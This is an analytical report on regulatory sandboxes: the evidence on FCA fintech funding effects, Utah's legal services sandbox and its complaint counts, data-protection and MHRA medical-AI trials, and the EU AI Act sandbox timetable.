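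After entering the sandbox, firms raised 15% more capital, or about $700,000 each, over two years than firms still waiting to enter. Their chance of raising any money rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive than comparable firms and took out substantially more patents.

The data came from PitchBook, a commercial database of investment deals, and covered early 2014 to mid-2019. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), an earlier version of the paper by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, reports that the FCA had accepted 118 firms in five cohorts by then. The economists found 106 of them in the database. They left out firms owned by large companies such as HSBC and Lloyds, because those firms don't raise money separately from their parent, and firms with important details missing. This left 56 firms, fewer than half of those the FCA had accepted.

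Suppose that the firms entering in June 2017 had been raising money in 6% of quarters and now do so in 10%. Over the same period, the figure for firms still waiting to enter rises from 6% to 7%. The general market then explains one point of the increase, which leaves three points for the sandbox. The economists made this comparison for all five cohorts at once with a regression, in which *f* stands for a firm and *t* for a quarter:

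*y*<sub>*ft*</sub> = *β* · post<sub>*ft*</sub> + *γ* · (*x*<sub>*f*</sub> × post<sub>*ft*</sub>) + *θ*<sub>*f*</sub> + *τ*<sub>*t*</sub> + *ε*<sub>*ft*</sub>

On the left, *y* is the firm's funding in that quarter, either based on the amount or recorded as 1 if the firm raised any money and 0 if it didn't. The variable "post" is 0 until the firm enters the sandbox and 1 from then on, so *β* measures the change that comes with entry. The constant *θ* differs for each firm and accounts for whatever stays the same about it, such as a talented founder. The constant *τ* differs for each quarter and accounts for whatever affects all firms at once, such as an investment boom. The characteristics in *x* are the firm's age, its chief executive's gender and whether it is based in London. They are multiplied by "post" so that the change after entry can be larger or smaller for, say, a London firm than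 for one elsewhere. The last term, *ε*, is the variation that the other terms don't account for.

The economists then compared 54 participants with 158 firms that had never entered the sandbox but had similar ages, locations, industries and chief executives. They again found an increase of about 15%.

The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* repeats the 50% and the 15% as a comparison between participants and their peers. The 50% is an increase from a low base. Firms in the sample raised money in 6.1% of quarters, and entering the sandbox added 3.1 percentage points. If each quarter is independent, a firm's chance of raising money at least once in two years rises from about 40% to 54%. This is a useful gain for a start-up, but almost half of participants would still raise nothing in that time.

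### How far to trust the 15%

The 15% estimate is less reliable than the 50% estimate, partly because of how the economists handled the 94% of quarters in which firms raised nothing. They used the logarithm of the amount raised, a standard way to estimate percentage changes. Zero has no logarithm, so they added 1 to every amount first.

The result then depends on the unit of money. When a firm goes from raising nothing to raising $1 million, the logged amount rises by 13.8 if the unit is a dollar, but by only 0.7 if the unit is a million dollars. Neither number is a percentage, since no percentage increase leads from zero to a million. The summary statistics in the 2020 version fit a unit of $100 million, in which the same change comes to 0.01. (The largest amount in the data is $387 million and the largest logged value is 1.583, which is the logarithm of 1 + 3.87.)

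The two headline results are also hard to reconcile. If firms raise money 50% more often and the average deal stays the same size, the total they raise should also rise by 50%. For the total to rise by only 15%, the average deal would have to shrink by almost a quarter.

To address possible problems caused by the zeros, Cornelli and colleagues tried two statistical models designed for such data, and both showed an increase after entry. But when they chose the outside firms by other matching methods, the estimate fell to between 3% and 6%. The main estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% range from about 2% to 27%. These results therefore support a rise in funding much more strongly than any particular estimate of its size.

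### Timing and a second study

Comparing early and late entrants accounts for how the FCA chooses firms, but not for when firms choose to apply. The FCA admits only firms that are ready to test, and a firm that is ready for customers is often ready for investors too. For example, a start-up that finishes its payments app in May, enters the sandbox in June and raises money in September might have raised it then anyway. Comparing it with firms in the next cohort can't show whether the sandbox helped, because their apps may be a year from completion.

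Cornelli and colleagues checked for some signs of this and found that the cohorts were broadly similar in age and in how many firms already had revenue, and that funding was not rising faster before entry. These checks make the result more credible, but a finished product could still cause a sudden jump in funding around the time of entry.

The fixed application rounds also helped researchers, since a firm that was ready in January might have to wait until June. The FCA later switched to year-round applications, which The Global City's *When regulation enables innovation* welcomes. But the switch makes research harder, because the date of entry now follows each firm's own progress more closely.

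Oxford economists Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) studied the same five cohorts in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* and reached a less favourable conclusion about participants. They paired each participant with a fast-growing start-up from the same industry and founding year. They then measured separately how participants differed from the other start-ups in general and how participants changed after entry.

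Participants had about 22 employees on average, twice as many as the other start-ups, and raised money in 17% of quarters, compared with 13% for the others. But they raised money less often after entering the sandbox (16% of quarters) than before (20%). Once the economists accounted for industry, date, age and location, they found no significant change after entry. They concluded that the sandbox did more to select good firms than to speed up their growth.

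However, their funding analysis included only 38 participants. When they compared early and late entrants, as Cornelli and colleagues had, the chance of raising money in a quarter rose by 2.1 percentage points after entry, with a 95% range from about −5 to +9. The 3.1-point gain that Cornelli and colleagues found in their larger study is well within that range, so the smaller study can't rule it out.

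Hellmann and colleagues suggest that the results may differ partly because of how each team treated age, location and similar characteristics. In the regression above, *β* on its own gives the effect for a firm whose characteristics are all zero, meaning a newly founded firm outside London whose chief executive is not a man. Four fifths of the firms in the sample had a male chief executive, about half were in London, and the median age was four years. Researchers can make *β* the effect for a firm with average characteristics by measuring each characteristic from its average. Cornelli and colleagues do not mention doing this, and if they didn't, their 15% estimate applies to a very unusual firm.

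Joining a financial sandbox seems likely to increase a firm's funding modestly. The larger of the two studies found this effect with several methods, and the smaller one is too imprecise to contradict it. But some of the difference between participants and other firms existed before the participants joined.

Hellmann and colleagues found stronger signs of a benefit to firms outside the sandbox. When one more start-up in an industry entered the sandbox, the number of new fast-growing companies in that industry was about 9% higher two quarters later. After a year, about 4% more of the other companies were raising money. The economists tested nine time gaps for each outcome, so one or two of their positive results could be due to chance, but the 9% result is probably too strong to be one of them.

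Imitation could explain the benefit. Hellmann and colleagues give the example of a crowdfunding platform that agreed with the FCA on a way for investors to certify themselves, using short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could then expect the FCA to accept the same method. If the benefit spreads this way, competitors need to find out what the regulator has accepted, which is another reason to publish exit reports.

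Investment in financial technology has also tended to surge in countries that opened sandboxes. This is weaker evidence, since regulators often open one in response to a growing industry. Nearly 85% of the regulators in a 2019 survey said they wanted to keep up with the market and learn about new products, as CGAP's *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows* reports. (CGAP is a partnership that works on financial services for poor people.)

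### Why investors responded

Cornelli and colleagues considered three reasons why investors might favour a firm in the sandbox. The firm gets publicity, the regulator's acceptance suggests that the firm is sound, and the case officer's advice makes it less likely to break the law or spend heavily on lawyers. They found support for the second and third reasons.

The gain in funding was about three times as large for firms under five years old as for older ones. Investors know least about young firms, so a signal from a regulator should help those firms most. Participants also attracted more first-time investors, and the share of American investors rose by 20 percentage points, though the rise for foreign investors as a whole was not statistically significant. The effect was about half as large for firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance, presumably because they needed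 less advice from the FCA.

Publicity is harder to rule out as an explanation than these results suggest, because young, little-known firms also gain the most from a mention on the FCA's website. The economists concede this in a footnote.

The timing of the rise in funding is consistent with investors treating admission to the sandbox as a stamp of approval. Funding rose within the first two quarters, often before the test was over, and after a year the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. If investors had been responding to test results or to a better product, the rise should have come later and lasted longer.

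Acceptance into a sandbox can attract investment without improving a firm's product. Cornelli and colleagues suggest that investors may take acceptance as a guarantee that a firm is innovative and viable. The FCA does look for innovation, but it says it doesn't focus on whether a business model is commercially viable or likely to make money for investors. Investors who rely on the sandbox for that are relying on a check the FCA has not made, though they can reasonably conclude that the firm's legal position is clearer than it was.

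The 2024 article's results on survival and patents are some evidence of a real improvement, but the money itself could explain both. Another $700,000 can keep a weak firm going for longer, and a firm needs money to develop and file a patent.

### Cost and demand in other countries

The British results, even if sound, come from one large, well-staffed regulator in a city full of financial firms. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) reports that the FCA had nearly 100 people working on financial technology, though not all of them on the sandbox. India's central bank had four or five people working on its sandbox. The British studies don't show whether investors would respond the same way to a smaller or less trusted regulator.

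CGAP and the World Bank asked 62 financial regulators about their experience in early 2019, and half replied. Sandboxes and similar schemes had between one and 25 full-time staff and cost from $25,000 to more than $1 million. The costs varied partly because not every regulator included salaries. Regulators that spent more also accepted more firms, and many told the World Bank that they had badly underestimated the work.

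The survey also shows that sandboxes reach few firms. The regulators that answered CGAP and the World Bank's *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019) had received 522 sandbox applications and accepted 200. Their advice desks had helped 1,390 of the 1,889 firms that asked. When regulators turned down an application, the most common specific reason was that the firm didn't need the sandbox.

Singapore's central bank gave guidance to about 140 firms in connection with its sandbox. Three quarters of the applications ended with the firm withdrawing or learning that it could go ahead without a sandbox. An advice desk could have given these firms the same valuable help at lower cost. The World Bank concludes that advice desks may suit most firms better, and that they avoid giving a few firms an advantage over their competitors.

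A sandbox that is cheap to run can also fail for lack of users. In December 2016, Australia introduced a sandbox in which eligible firms only had to notify the regulator before they started testing. The rules on what firms could test were so narrow that only one start-up used it in the first seven months. The government later drafted rules that covered more products and doubled the test period to 24 months.

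Morocco's central bank began studying whether to create a sandbox in 2017 and decided against it. It thought individual arrangements would be unfair to other firms and found the results from abroad inconclusive. Most of the firms that approached it could operate under existing law. For the rest, parliament would have had to change the law, and a firm could finish its trial long before that happened. The bank chose to set up a single contact point for firms and an innovation laboratory instead.

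Cornelli and colleagues cite a 2019 report for the UN Secretary-General's adviser on inclusive finance, which similarly warned that sandboxes are "not always the answer". For a regulator with few applicants and a small budget, an advice desk is the better first step. Running one will also show the regulator whether enough firms have questions that only a live test can answer.

### Harm, rules and foresight

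Helping firms raise money is a different task from overseeing them, and it can increase the harm done by poor oversight. Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, and nobody notices during the trial. If the regulator's approval then helps the lender raise money and grow from 10,000 applicants a year to 15,000, a study of funding would count the lender as a success, even though its wrongful refusals would rise from 200 a year to 300.

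Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that sandboxes were too new for anyone to measure their effects on consumers or financial stability. The World Bank reported that year that no country had recorded a consumer complaint against a firm in a sandbox. This is reassuring only if customers knew where to complain and somebody kept count. The trials were also small. Even if all 200 firms in the survey had run a test without serious harm, as many as 1.5% of such tests could still cause serious harm, by the rule of three. The World Bank suggests surveying customers after a test, which would find at least some of those who never complain.

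A few trials did measure results for customers. HSBC and a start-up called Pariti tested an app in the FCA's sandbox that moved money into savings by automatic rules. Its users saved about 20% more than similar customers outside the trial. In the United States, the consumer-finance regulator compared an AI model from the lender Upstart with a traditional model by running the same loan applications through both. Upstart's model approved 27% more borrowers, at interest rates 16% lower. These findings cover only two products, so they can't show whether sandboxes in general leave customers better or worse off.

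Regulators have paid more attention to whether sandboxes change the rules. In the survey by CGAP and the World Bank, 11 of 24 regulators said that their sandbox, advice desk or similar scheme had led to a change in regulation. Some officials the World Bank interviewed credited such changes to regular contact with firms, which doesn't require a sandbox. CGAP found little quantitative evidence that sandboxes lead to substantial changes in regulation.

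Thailand's sandbox is one of the clearest successes. In 2017 the country's central bank let eight financial institutions test a standard QR code for payments, and five of them received approval to offer it to the public. By the end of 2019, more than 3.7 million merchants accepted QR code payments, compared with 140,000 that took cards. The sandbox was only part of the reason, because Thailand already had a national payment system that the codes could use.

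Even the figures from Thailand measure only how many people used the new standard, not how well it protected them. A count of rule changes is even less informative, because it counts careless rules and good ones equally. Malaysia drafted rules on checking customers' identities online after two start-ups and seven banks had tested such checks in a sandbox. Its central bank could assess those rules by comparing the share of fraudulent accounts among customers who joined online with the share among those who joined in person.

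The evidence is weakest on whether sandboxes help regulators anticipate problems. About 73% of regulators told the World Bank that running one had improved their understanding of financial technology, but this is a self-assessment. Only 7% reported that a test had led them to make a firm change its business model, which may mean that nearly all the products were sound or that the regulators missed faults. In 2019 the FCA considered whether its help made firms more open with it and fairer to their customers, but said it didn't have enough evidence to tell.

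A regulator could cheaply test how well it predicts problems. Before and after each trial, its staff would write down what they expected to go wrong with the product and how likely they thought it was. Five years later, an independent reviewer would compare both lists with complaints, enforcement cases and business failures. Suppose that 40 products had eventually caused serious problems, and that staff had predicted 10 of the problems before the trials and 25 after them. The regulator would have learned a good deal from the trials about what could go wrong. If staff had predicted only 11 after the trials, it would have learned almost nothing, even if the firms had raised a lot of money.

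## What sandboxes outside finance have shown

Financial regulators rarely counted harm to customers. The Utah Supreme Court, which regulates the state's lawyers, set out to count it when it opened a sandbox for legal services in August 2020. Data-protection authorities and Britain's medicines regulator have also published results from their sandboxes, though mostly about the law and the technology.

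### How Utah counted legal harm

Most US states let only lawyers practise law and forbid anyone else to own a share of a law firm. Many people therefore go without legal help. A commission of the Utah State Bar reported in 2015 that defendants represented themselves in 98% of debt-collection cases and 97% of eviction cases, according to ABA Journal's *New rules issued for Utah's regulatory sandbox program*. Utah's legal sandbox, which is separate from the state's AI sandbox, waives one or both of these rules for approved organisations.

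The founding order, included in committee papers from the Utah Supreme Court (2025), told the office running the sandbox to compare the risks of a new service with the help people could otherwise get, which was often none. Enforcement would generally begin only when harm passed a set threshold, so the order accepted that some clients would be left worse off and get no official response, though they could still sue.

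The office recognised three kinds of harm. A client might get a wrong or inappropriate legal result, fail to use a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, or buy an unnecessary or unsuitable service. A tenant who lost the chance to contest an eviction because software gave the wrong deadline would have suffered the second kind. The office did not list overpaying, although it was in the 2019 proposal on which Utah based the sandbox. That proposal came from IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver.

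The office looked for these harms in three ways. Participants reported what each client had asked for, received and paid, and how the case ended. The office checked this data every month for poor outcomes or disproportionate costs. Clients could complain through a link on each participant's website. Utah lawyers also audited case files from services that relied on non-lawyers or software. IAALS describes an audit procedure in which two lawyers independently review 20 files with the names removed.

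IAALS also evaluated the sandbox, in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025). It reports 76,216 services by January 2024 and nine complaints about one of the three harms, or one for every 8,468 services. (The paper gives this rate as less than 0.01%, but it is 0.012%. It also gives the total number of complaints as 14, but its rate of one per 4,011 services corresponds to 19.) By March 2023, the office had investigated all seven such complaints made by then and found that the participants had settled them to everyone's satisfaction.

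### What nine complaints can prove

The rate of harm is at least as high as the rate of complaints, and it may be much higher. Someone who receives a badly drafted will, for example, is unlikely to complain, because the mistake may be discovered only after their death. If one harmed client in 50 complained, nine complaints would mean 450 harmed clients, or about one for every 170 services. Some people the court consulted thought this way of collecting complaints was too passive, and in 2023 the court required participants to send every client a short survey with a link for complaints.

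Audits can find mistakes that clients miss, but the office had completed only three by January 2024. The auditors found no material or substantial harm and rated the services at least satisfactory. If each audit covered 20 files, the auditors found no serious harm in 60 files, but by the rule of three, up to 5% of similar files could still contain some. Eisenberg, a Utah trial lawyer who represents consumers, complained in 2022 that the office had not released information about how it conducted the audits.

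Most of the services were also fairly conventional. Lawyers working for businesses partly or wholly owned by outsiders delivered about four fifths of them. Non-lawyers and software delivered about 14,000, with a lawyer involved. Even if all nine complaints had concerned those 14,000 services, the rate would have been only about one in 1,550. But the court approved just one organisation to provide services without continuing supervision by a lawyer, and it withdrew before serving anyone, so there are no data on software that gives legal advice on its own.

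There is also no comparable complaint rate for ordinary law firms. The founding order called for a comparison with existing services, but Cornett and colleagues point out that nobody systematically tracks the quality of those services in a form researchers can use. One complaint per 8,468 services might therefore be far better than the usual rate or no different.

Even with these limits, the complaint count is more evidence than almost any financial sandbox has produced. It suggests that widespread, obvious harm is unlikely, because if thousands of clients had clearly lost money or a case, they would probably have made more than nine complaints. But it can't rule out harm that clients don't recognise.

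The benefits of Utah's legal services sandbox are harder to measure. By September 2022, participants had served people in 15 of the 17 Utah counties with fewer than one lawyer per 1,000 residents, according to the *Office of Legal Services Innovation Update* (2022). IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* estimates that each dollar spent in the first three years produced between $1.17 and $1.71 of social value. The sandbox was based on IAALS's own proposal, which is a reason to read the estimate cautiously.

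### Why Utah sent most participants away

The court had approved 51 organisations by January 2024. Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025) reports that only 11 remained by the end of April 2025.

The court decided to keep only participants with a new way of reaching underserved people in Utah, and the complaints were not its main reason. It explained in a letter of September 2024 that three quarters of the participants were businesses with non-lawyer owners whose lawyers did ordinary legal work. These businesses took up a disproportionate share of the office's time. Some had used their approval to suggest that the court endorsed them, and a sizeable group had no real presence in Utah. The participants were also so varied that the office struggled to analyse their data.

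It did cite harm in one field, immigration, which was by then the second most common type of service in the sandbox. It stopped accepting for-profit companies that mainly offered immigration services, which it thought posed an outsized risk to clients and offered little useful innovation.

The office cost about $384,000 a year to run, and the court expected new fees to raise only about $25,000 in their first year. The Utah State Bar, whose members compete with the participants, had objected to subsidising the office and wanted tighter entry rules. In 2023 the court adopted several of the Bar's suggestions and planned to move the office's administration to the Bar, while keeping the final decision on who could participate. Earlier sections described the risk that officials grow too close to the companies they supervise. In Utah, established lawyers could also influence how a regulator treated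 their new competitors.

Arizona changed its rules in the same year as Utah, but without a sandbox. Its supreme court repealed the ban on outside ownership and began licensing firms with outside owners. The number of these firms grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in April 2025. Rocket Lawyer, an online legal service and one of the first companies in Utah's sandbox, withdrew and shifted its efforts to Arizona, according to ABA Journal's *Nearly 30 legal entities may leave Utah's regulatory sandbox program*.

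Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca (2025) studied both states in *Legal Innovation After Reform* and found minimal harm to consumers. Ricca was the first director of Utah's office. If the finding is right, Arizona didn't need a sandbox to allow outside ownership safely, although critics there worry about private-equity owners and a concentration of firms in personal-injury work. Utah's sandbox was more useful for testing whether trained non-lawyers and software could safely give legal help, which Arizona's ownership reform did not address. Only Utah's programme included non-profits that focus on people with low incomes.

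### Data protection in Britain and Norway

A data-protection sandbox usually tests a legal argument. The UK Information Commissioner's Office tried out its sandbox in 2019 with ten projects, chosen from 64 applications. Norway's authority, Datatilsynet, followed a year later. DataGuidance's *Norway* reports that all four projects in the round Datatilsynet announced in December 2023 involved generative AI, although the authority had not planned this.

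One of the first Norwegian projects came from NAV, the national welfare agency. NAV wanted a model to predict how long people on sick leave would stay off work, so that its advisers could call fewer of them to unnecessary follow-up meetings. It asked Datatilsynet whether the law allowed this. Datatilsynet answered that NAV had a legal basis for using predictions to support an adviser's decision, but that it was doubtful whether NAV could use past claimants' records to develop the model.

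This answer was more useful than a yes or no. The laws that let a welfare agency handle personal data generally cover the case an adviser is working on, but a model has to learn from thousands of people whose cases closed long ago. A clearer law could solve this problem, which NAV could not fix by redesigning its software. Other public agencies with similar plans would now know to check their legal basis for training a model before spending money on one.

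A more recent project, outside AI, had a similar result. The banking group Eika and the consultancy KPMG asked how far banks could share customer data to detect money laundering. Datatilsynet reported in February 2026 that current rules allow some sharing, but not much. Datatilsynet has also run a sandbox with Norway's financial supervisor, an arrangement that helps with questions that fall under two sets of rules.

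Norway's sandbox avoids one weakness of the EU's AI sandboxes, which let companies keep their exit reports private. Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, offers free guidance "in exchange for full openness about the assessments that are made" and uses the projects to write guidelines for others. This openness may deter companies with secrets to protect, but those that join can't keep an unwelcome assessment private.

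These projects seldom measure the effect on the people whose data is involved. NAV's project could have compared the model's predictions for different groups, such as people with mental illnesses and people with physical illnesses, and counted how often people in each group went without a meeting they needed. Only a trial can produce these results, although a legal opinion can require that they be collected.

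### Medical AI in British hospitals

The MHRA's AI Airlock did run experiments. Its pilot lasted from May 2024 to March 2025 and admitted five of 40 applicants, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). One participant, Lenus Health, withdrew. Participants received help with a test plan and access to experts, but taking part did not count as regulatory approval.

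The tests took place in workshops, on computers or in hospitals. In the hospital tests, doctors worked with the AI and real, anonymised patient data, but nobody used the AI's output to make decisions about patients. This is much safer than Utah's prescribing pilots, though it can't show how patients fare when doctors act on the AI's advice.

A project with Newton's Tree, a company whose software monitors other medical AI while doctors use it, reviewed 180 reports at two hospital sites for bad data, declining accuracy and signs that doctors were trusting the AI too much. At one site it found a pattern of over-reliance. Tiredness, time pressure, distraction and level of experience contributed. The MHRA concluded that manufacturers and hospitals needed guidance on who should watch for over-reliance and when they should raise an alarm.

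The finding matters for any law that relies on human oversight, but the project covered only two sites, which is too few to show how common the problem is. The doctors also knew that the output would not affect a patient, which might have made them less careful than usual.

AutoMedica tested SmartGuideline, a program that uses a language model to answer doctors' questions. It first looks up relevant passages in national clinical guidelines and bases its answer on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Across 436 medical questions, it invented nothing, while a model without this step invented something in 23 answers, or about 5%. By the rule of three, SmartGuideline's true rate could still be as high as 0.7%. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort*, the program also gives no answer when it lacks enough information. Refusing difficult questions reduces mistakes, so the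 number of refusals matters as much as the number of inventions.

Philips produced 4,000 artificial radiology reports with a language model to find out whether such data could help show that a medical device works. Human reviewers and automated methods, including another language model, checked the reports. The MHRA warned that using one language model to check another could be circular, since similar models may share weaknesses and miss each other's errors. It recommended more research before regulators accept such evidence. The fourth company, OncoFlow, explored how to explain an AI system's reasoning to different audiences, and found that British device regulations do not specify what counts as an adequate explanation.

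The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* shows that the companies ran all the computer and hospital tests in the Airlock's second phase and analysed the results. The regulator helped choose the questions and methods. This saves a small agency a lot of work, but it means the evidence for changing the rules comes from companies that the rules will bind. Re-running even one test per company would give the MHRA some idea of how far to trust the rest.

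The findings have gone to a national commission that advises the MHRA on regulating AI in health care, and they will inform new guidance. They have not yet led to a change in the law.

London Region I, the scheme for up to ten manufacturers, goes further by putting AI devices into live clinical use. The MHRA runs it with the London branch of NHS England and the city's health innovation networks. Both hospitals and manufacturers can put themselves forward, so the organisers can match products to clinics that need them. The scheme is meant to produce evidence on safety and effectiveness and to clarify how other hospitals can adopt a successful device.

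No results are out yet. The scheme could answer the question that Newton's Tree left open, by measuring over-reliance when a patient's treatment depends on the doctor's judgement. To do that, the hospitals would need to record both what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's suggestion and what the doctor finally decided. The final decision alone can't show whether the doctor agreed with the AI or merely deferred to it.

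### When the relief runs out

Energy trials show that a waiver can make an experiment look more viable than it is. From 2017, Germany's SINTEG programme tested ways of running power grids with more wind and solar energy in five regions. Ordinary grid charges penalised some of the experiments. For example, a factory that used more electricity on a windy day could pay higher charges because its peak demand had risen. A special ordinance let participants reclaim such losses, but it expired in June 2022. After that, factories could still use more electricity on windy days, but they risked higher charges that they could no longer reclaim.

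Utah's legal sandbox will expire in August 2027 unless the court renews it. Participants can earn an annual licence with lighter reporting duties, but not a permanent one. Some told IAALS's evaluators that this uncertainty made them hesitate to take part. A court committee has been working on permanent rules for outside ownership, paralegals, community advocates and legal AI.

The court offered to let lawyers at some of the businesses it removed from the sandbox in 2024 keep working there without facing discipline, even though the existing ownership or business model broke the ordinary rules. This protected firms that had relied on the waiver, and probably their clients too, but it also left those firms with a privilege that new competitors couldn't obtain.

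### What only a trial could reveal

| Sandbox | Relief | Participants | What it measured | Rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah legal services | Waivers of limits on ownership and legal practice | 51 approved by January 2024; 11 left in April 2025 | Services, prices, outcomes, complaints; three audits | Committee drafting permanent rules |
| Data protection, UK and Norway | Guidance | Ten in the first British phase; about four a year in Norway | Mainly what the law allows | Guidelines for other organisations in Norway |
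| AI Airlock pilot, UK | Guidance and help with testing | Five admitted; four finished | Invented answers, over-reliance, gaps in the rules | Recommendations for guidance |
| London Region I, UK | Supervised use in hospitals and clinics | Up to ten manufacturers | Safety and effectiveness (planned) | None yet |
| SINTEG energy trials, Germany | Refunds of some electricity charges | Five regions | How grids cope with more wind and solar power | Refunds expired in June 2022 |

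A consultation would probably have missed the over-reliance at the British hospital, because people who trust a machine too much seldom know it. An inspector who examined only the software would have found nothing wrong, because the problem was how tired people used it. The problem was discovered because somebody recorded them using it.

Utah's court similarly used its sandbox to learn how many companies would use non-lawyers or software and how many would simply bring outside investors into ordinary law firms. It let companies in and counted the services they actually provided. Nobody could know the split before the sandbox opened, and companies have every reason to describe their plans as innovative in a consultation.

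The Norwegian cases are less clear. Even without a sandbox, an experienced lawyer could have spotted the gap between using a model and building one, and a good advice desk might have given NAV the same answer. Datatilsynet needed a real project with enough technical detail to expose the problem, but not a live trial.

A live trial is worth running when the answer to the regulator's question depends on how people behave. Even then, the regulator needs to know how many cases there were, how many went wrong, and how those results compare with an alternative. AutoMedica's test counted its cases and had a second model answer the same questions for comparison. Utah knew the number of cases but had no comparison. The regulator also has to check some of the evidence itself, as Utah's auditors did on a small scale.

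Sandboxes don't help if the products regulators most need to understand never enter them. Utah was willing to license legal software that worked without a lawyer, but after more than three years no client had used any. Cost and delay were part of the reason. According to the sandbox's leaders, some companies also stayed away because they could have offered such a service only in Utah, which was too small a market to justify building it.

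## Joining national sandboxes across borders

Like Utah's legal sandbox, any sandbox whose results count in only one place may offer a market too small to justify the effort. Doctronic's agreement, for example, lets its chatbot renew prescriptions only for Utah residents. To offer the service in Nevada, the company would have to satisfy Nevada's rules, and officials there could ignore the results from Utah.

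A company in the EU is better placed because the AI Act applies in all 27 member states. Once the Ljubljana company completes its conformity assessment, it can sell its recruitment software in Lisbon too. But each country's authorities enforce the Act on their own territory. AKOS might conclude that recruiters have enough control over the ranking, and a Portuguese inspector might later decide that they don't. If AKOS's conclusion holds only in Slovenia, which has about two million people, it is of little use to a company that hopes to make most of its sales elsewhere.

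Regulators have a similar problem. According to the Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes and AI innovation in Europe*, an AI system's inputs and outputs often cross borders, so a single national sandbox has trouble overseeing the system. The Ljubljana company might build on an American model, run its software on Irish servers and rank applicants in Vienna. AKOS would have direct authority over only part of this work.

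### What a joint trial has to settle

If the company wanted to test its software in Slovenia, Austria and Italy, three six-month trials in a row would take a year and a half, and by then the first results might be for an outdated version. Running the trials at the same time would be quicker, but the company's 30 employees would have to agree on a sandbox plan with each of the three authorities and answer to all of them. A joint trial could avoid most of this work if the authorities settled some matters beforehand.

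National sandboxes that join across borders would need to apply the same entry criteria in the same way. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) reports that Spain's first call for applications gave 20% of the marks for how innovative or technically complex a product was. If Austria gave 50% to the same criterion, it could reject a useful but ordinary product that Spain would admit.

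They would also need the same tests and pass marks. If AKOS requires software to find at least 40 of the recruiters' 50 best candidates and Austria requires 45, software that finds 42 would pass only with AKOS.

Shared tests also produce more evidence. If the software treats all 400 applicants fairly in each of three countries, then by the rule of three the highest plausible rate of unfair treatment is 0.25% for the pooled 1,200 applicants, compared with 0.75% for one country. But the results can be pooled only if the software performs equally well in every country. If it reads Italian applications less accurately, only the 400 Italian cases are evidence of how often that causes harm, and the highest plausible rate for Italy stays at 0.75%.

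The three authorities must also decide who is responsible when something goes wrong: who can stop the test, who investigates a complaint from an applicant in Graz, and who tells the other two. Privacy law is particularly difficult because, if only the Slovenian data-protection authority helped supervise the project, the Austrian and Italian ones might still fine the company.

Finally, the results have to count in all three countries. This is called mutual recognition, and it can mean very different things. Austria might accept a Slovenian test report as evidence, promise not to repeat the test, or treat the product as legal because Slovenia had approved it. The last option would save the company the most work, but a mistake by AKOS could then harm people in Austria.

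### Europe's timetable

The EU's 2024 AI Act required every member state to have a national sandbox running by 2 August 2026. A government could meet this duty by setting one up jointly with other countries, or by joining an existing sandbox that served its companies equally well (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, used public information to see how far governments had got by June 2025, a little over a year before the deadline.

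| Stage in June 2025 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Sandbox running | Spain |
| Actively preparing one | Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |
| Plans announced | Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg, Netherlands |
| No detailed public plans | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Malta, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |

The list leaves out Greece. Experience with financial sandboxes may have helped, since eight of the ten countries in the first three rows had run one, compared with about half of those in the last row. With so few countries, though, the difference could easily be due to chance.

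By May 2026, only one of the 27 EU countries had an operational sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). That month, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, provisionally agreed to move the deadline.

The new deadline is 2 August 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the Council had wanted four months more. The change is part of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The regulation also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

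Under the original timetable, the sandboxes and most of the high-risk requirements were due on the same day, which could have left companies no time to use a sandbox to prepare. Now the sandboxes must open at least four months before the requirements apply to recruitment software. This is a small improvement. If AKOS opened on the last permitted day and took the full three months to answer an application, the Ljubljana company would have about a month for its project before the requirements applied. A maker of AI for medical devices would have nine months, because its requirements apply later.

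The Commission adopted the common rules for AI sandboxes, Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026, three months after the old deadline for governments and less than nine months before the new one. This leaves little time for countries that have to pass a law, choose an authority and hire staff. The recitals on Europalov encourage governments to start pilot projects before they formally name an authority.

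On 4 December 2026, the member states agreed on their recommendation about sandboxes in general. It encourages cross-border sandboxes and says the countries involved should agree on how to permit the experiment, who is responsible for what, and which legal and administrative arrangements apply, according to The Brussels Times. It also calls for joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes. These are sensible things to settle, but the recommendation isn't binding. The Commission proposed it for fields that EU legislation does not yet cover (Europalov, *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon*, 2026), so AI sandboxes will mostly follow the November regulation.

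### How many are running

The number of sandboxes operating under the AI Act is probably still small, though the May 2026 count of one may be out of date. Some of the countries that started early could have opened a sandbox since then. But Spain's first group finished in June, AKOS has yet to issue its call, and the Czech standards agency has been asking organisations what they would want from a sandbox. The deadline is eight months away, so most governments are under no legal pressure to open one now.

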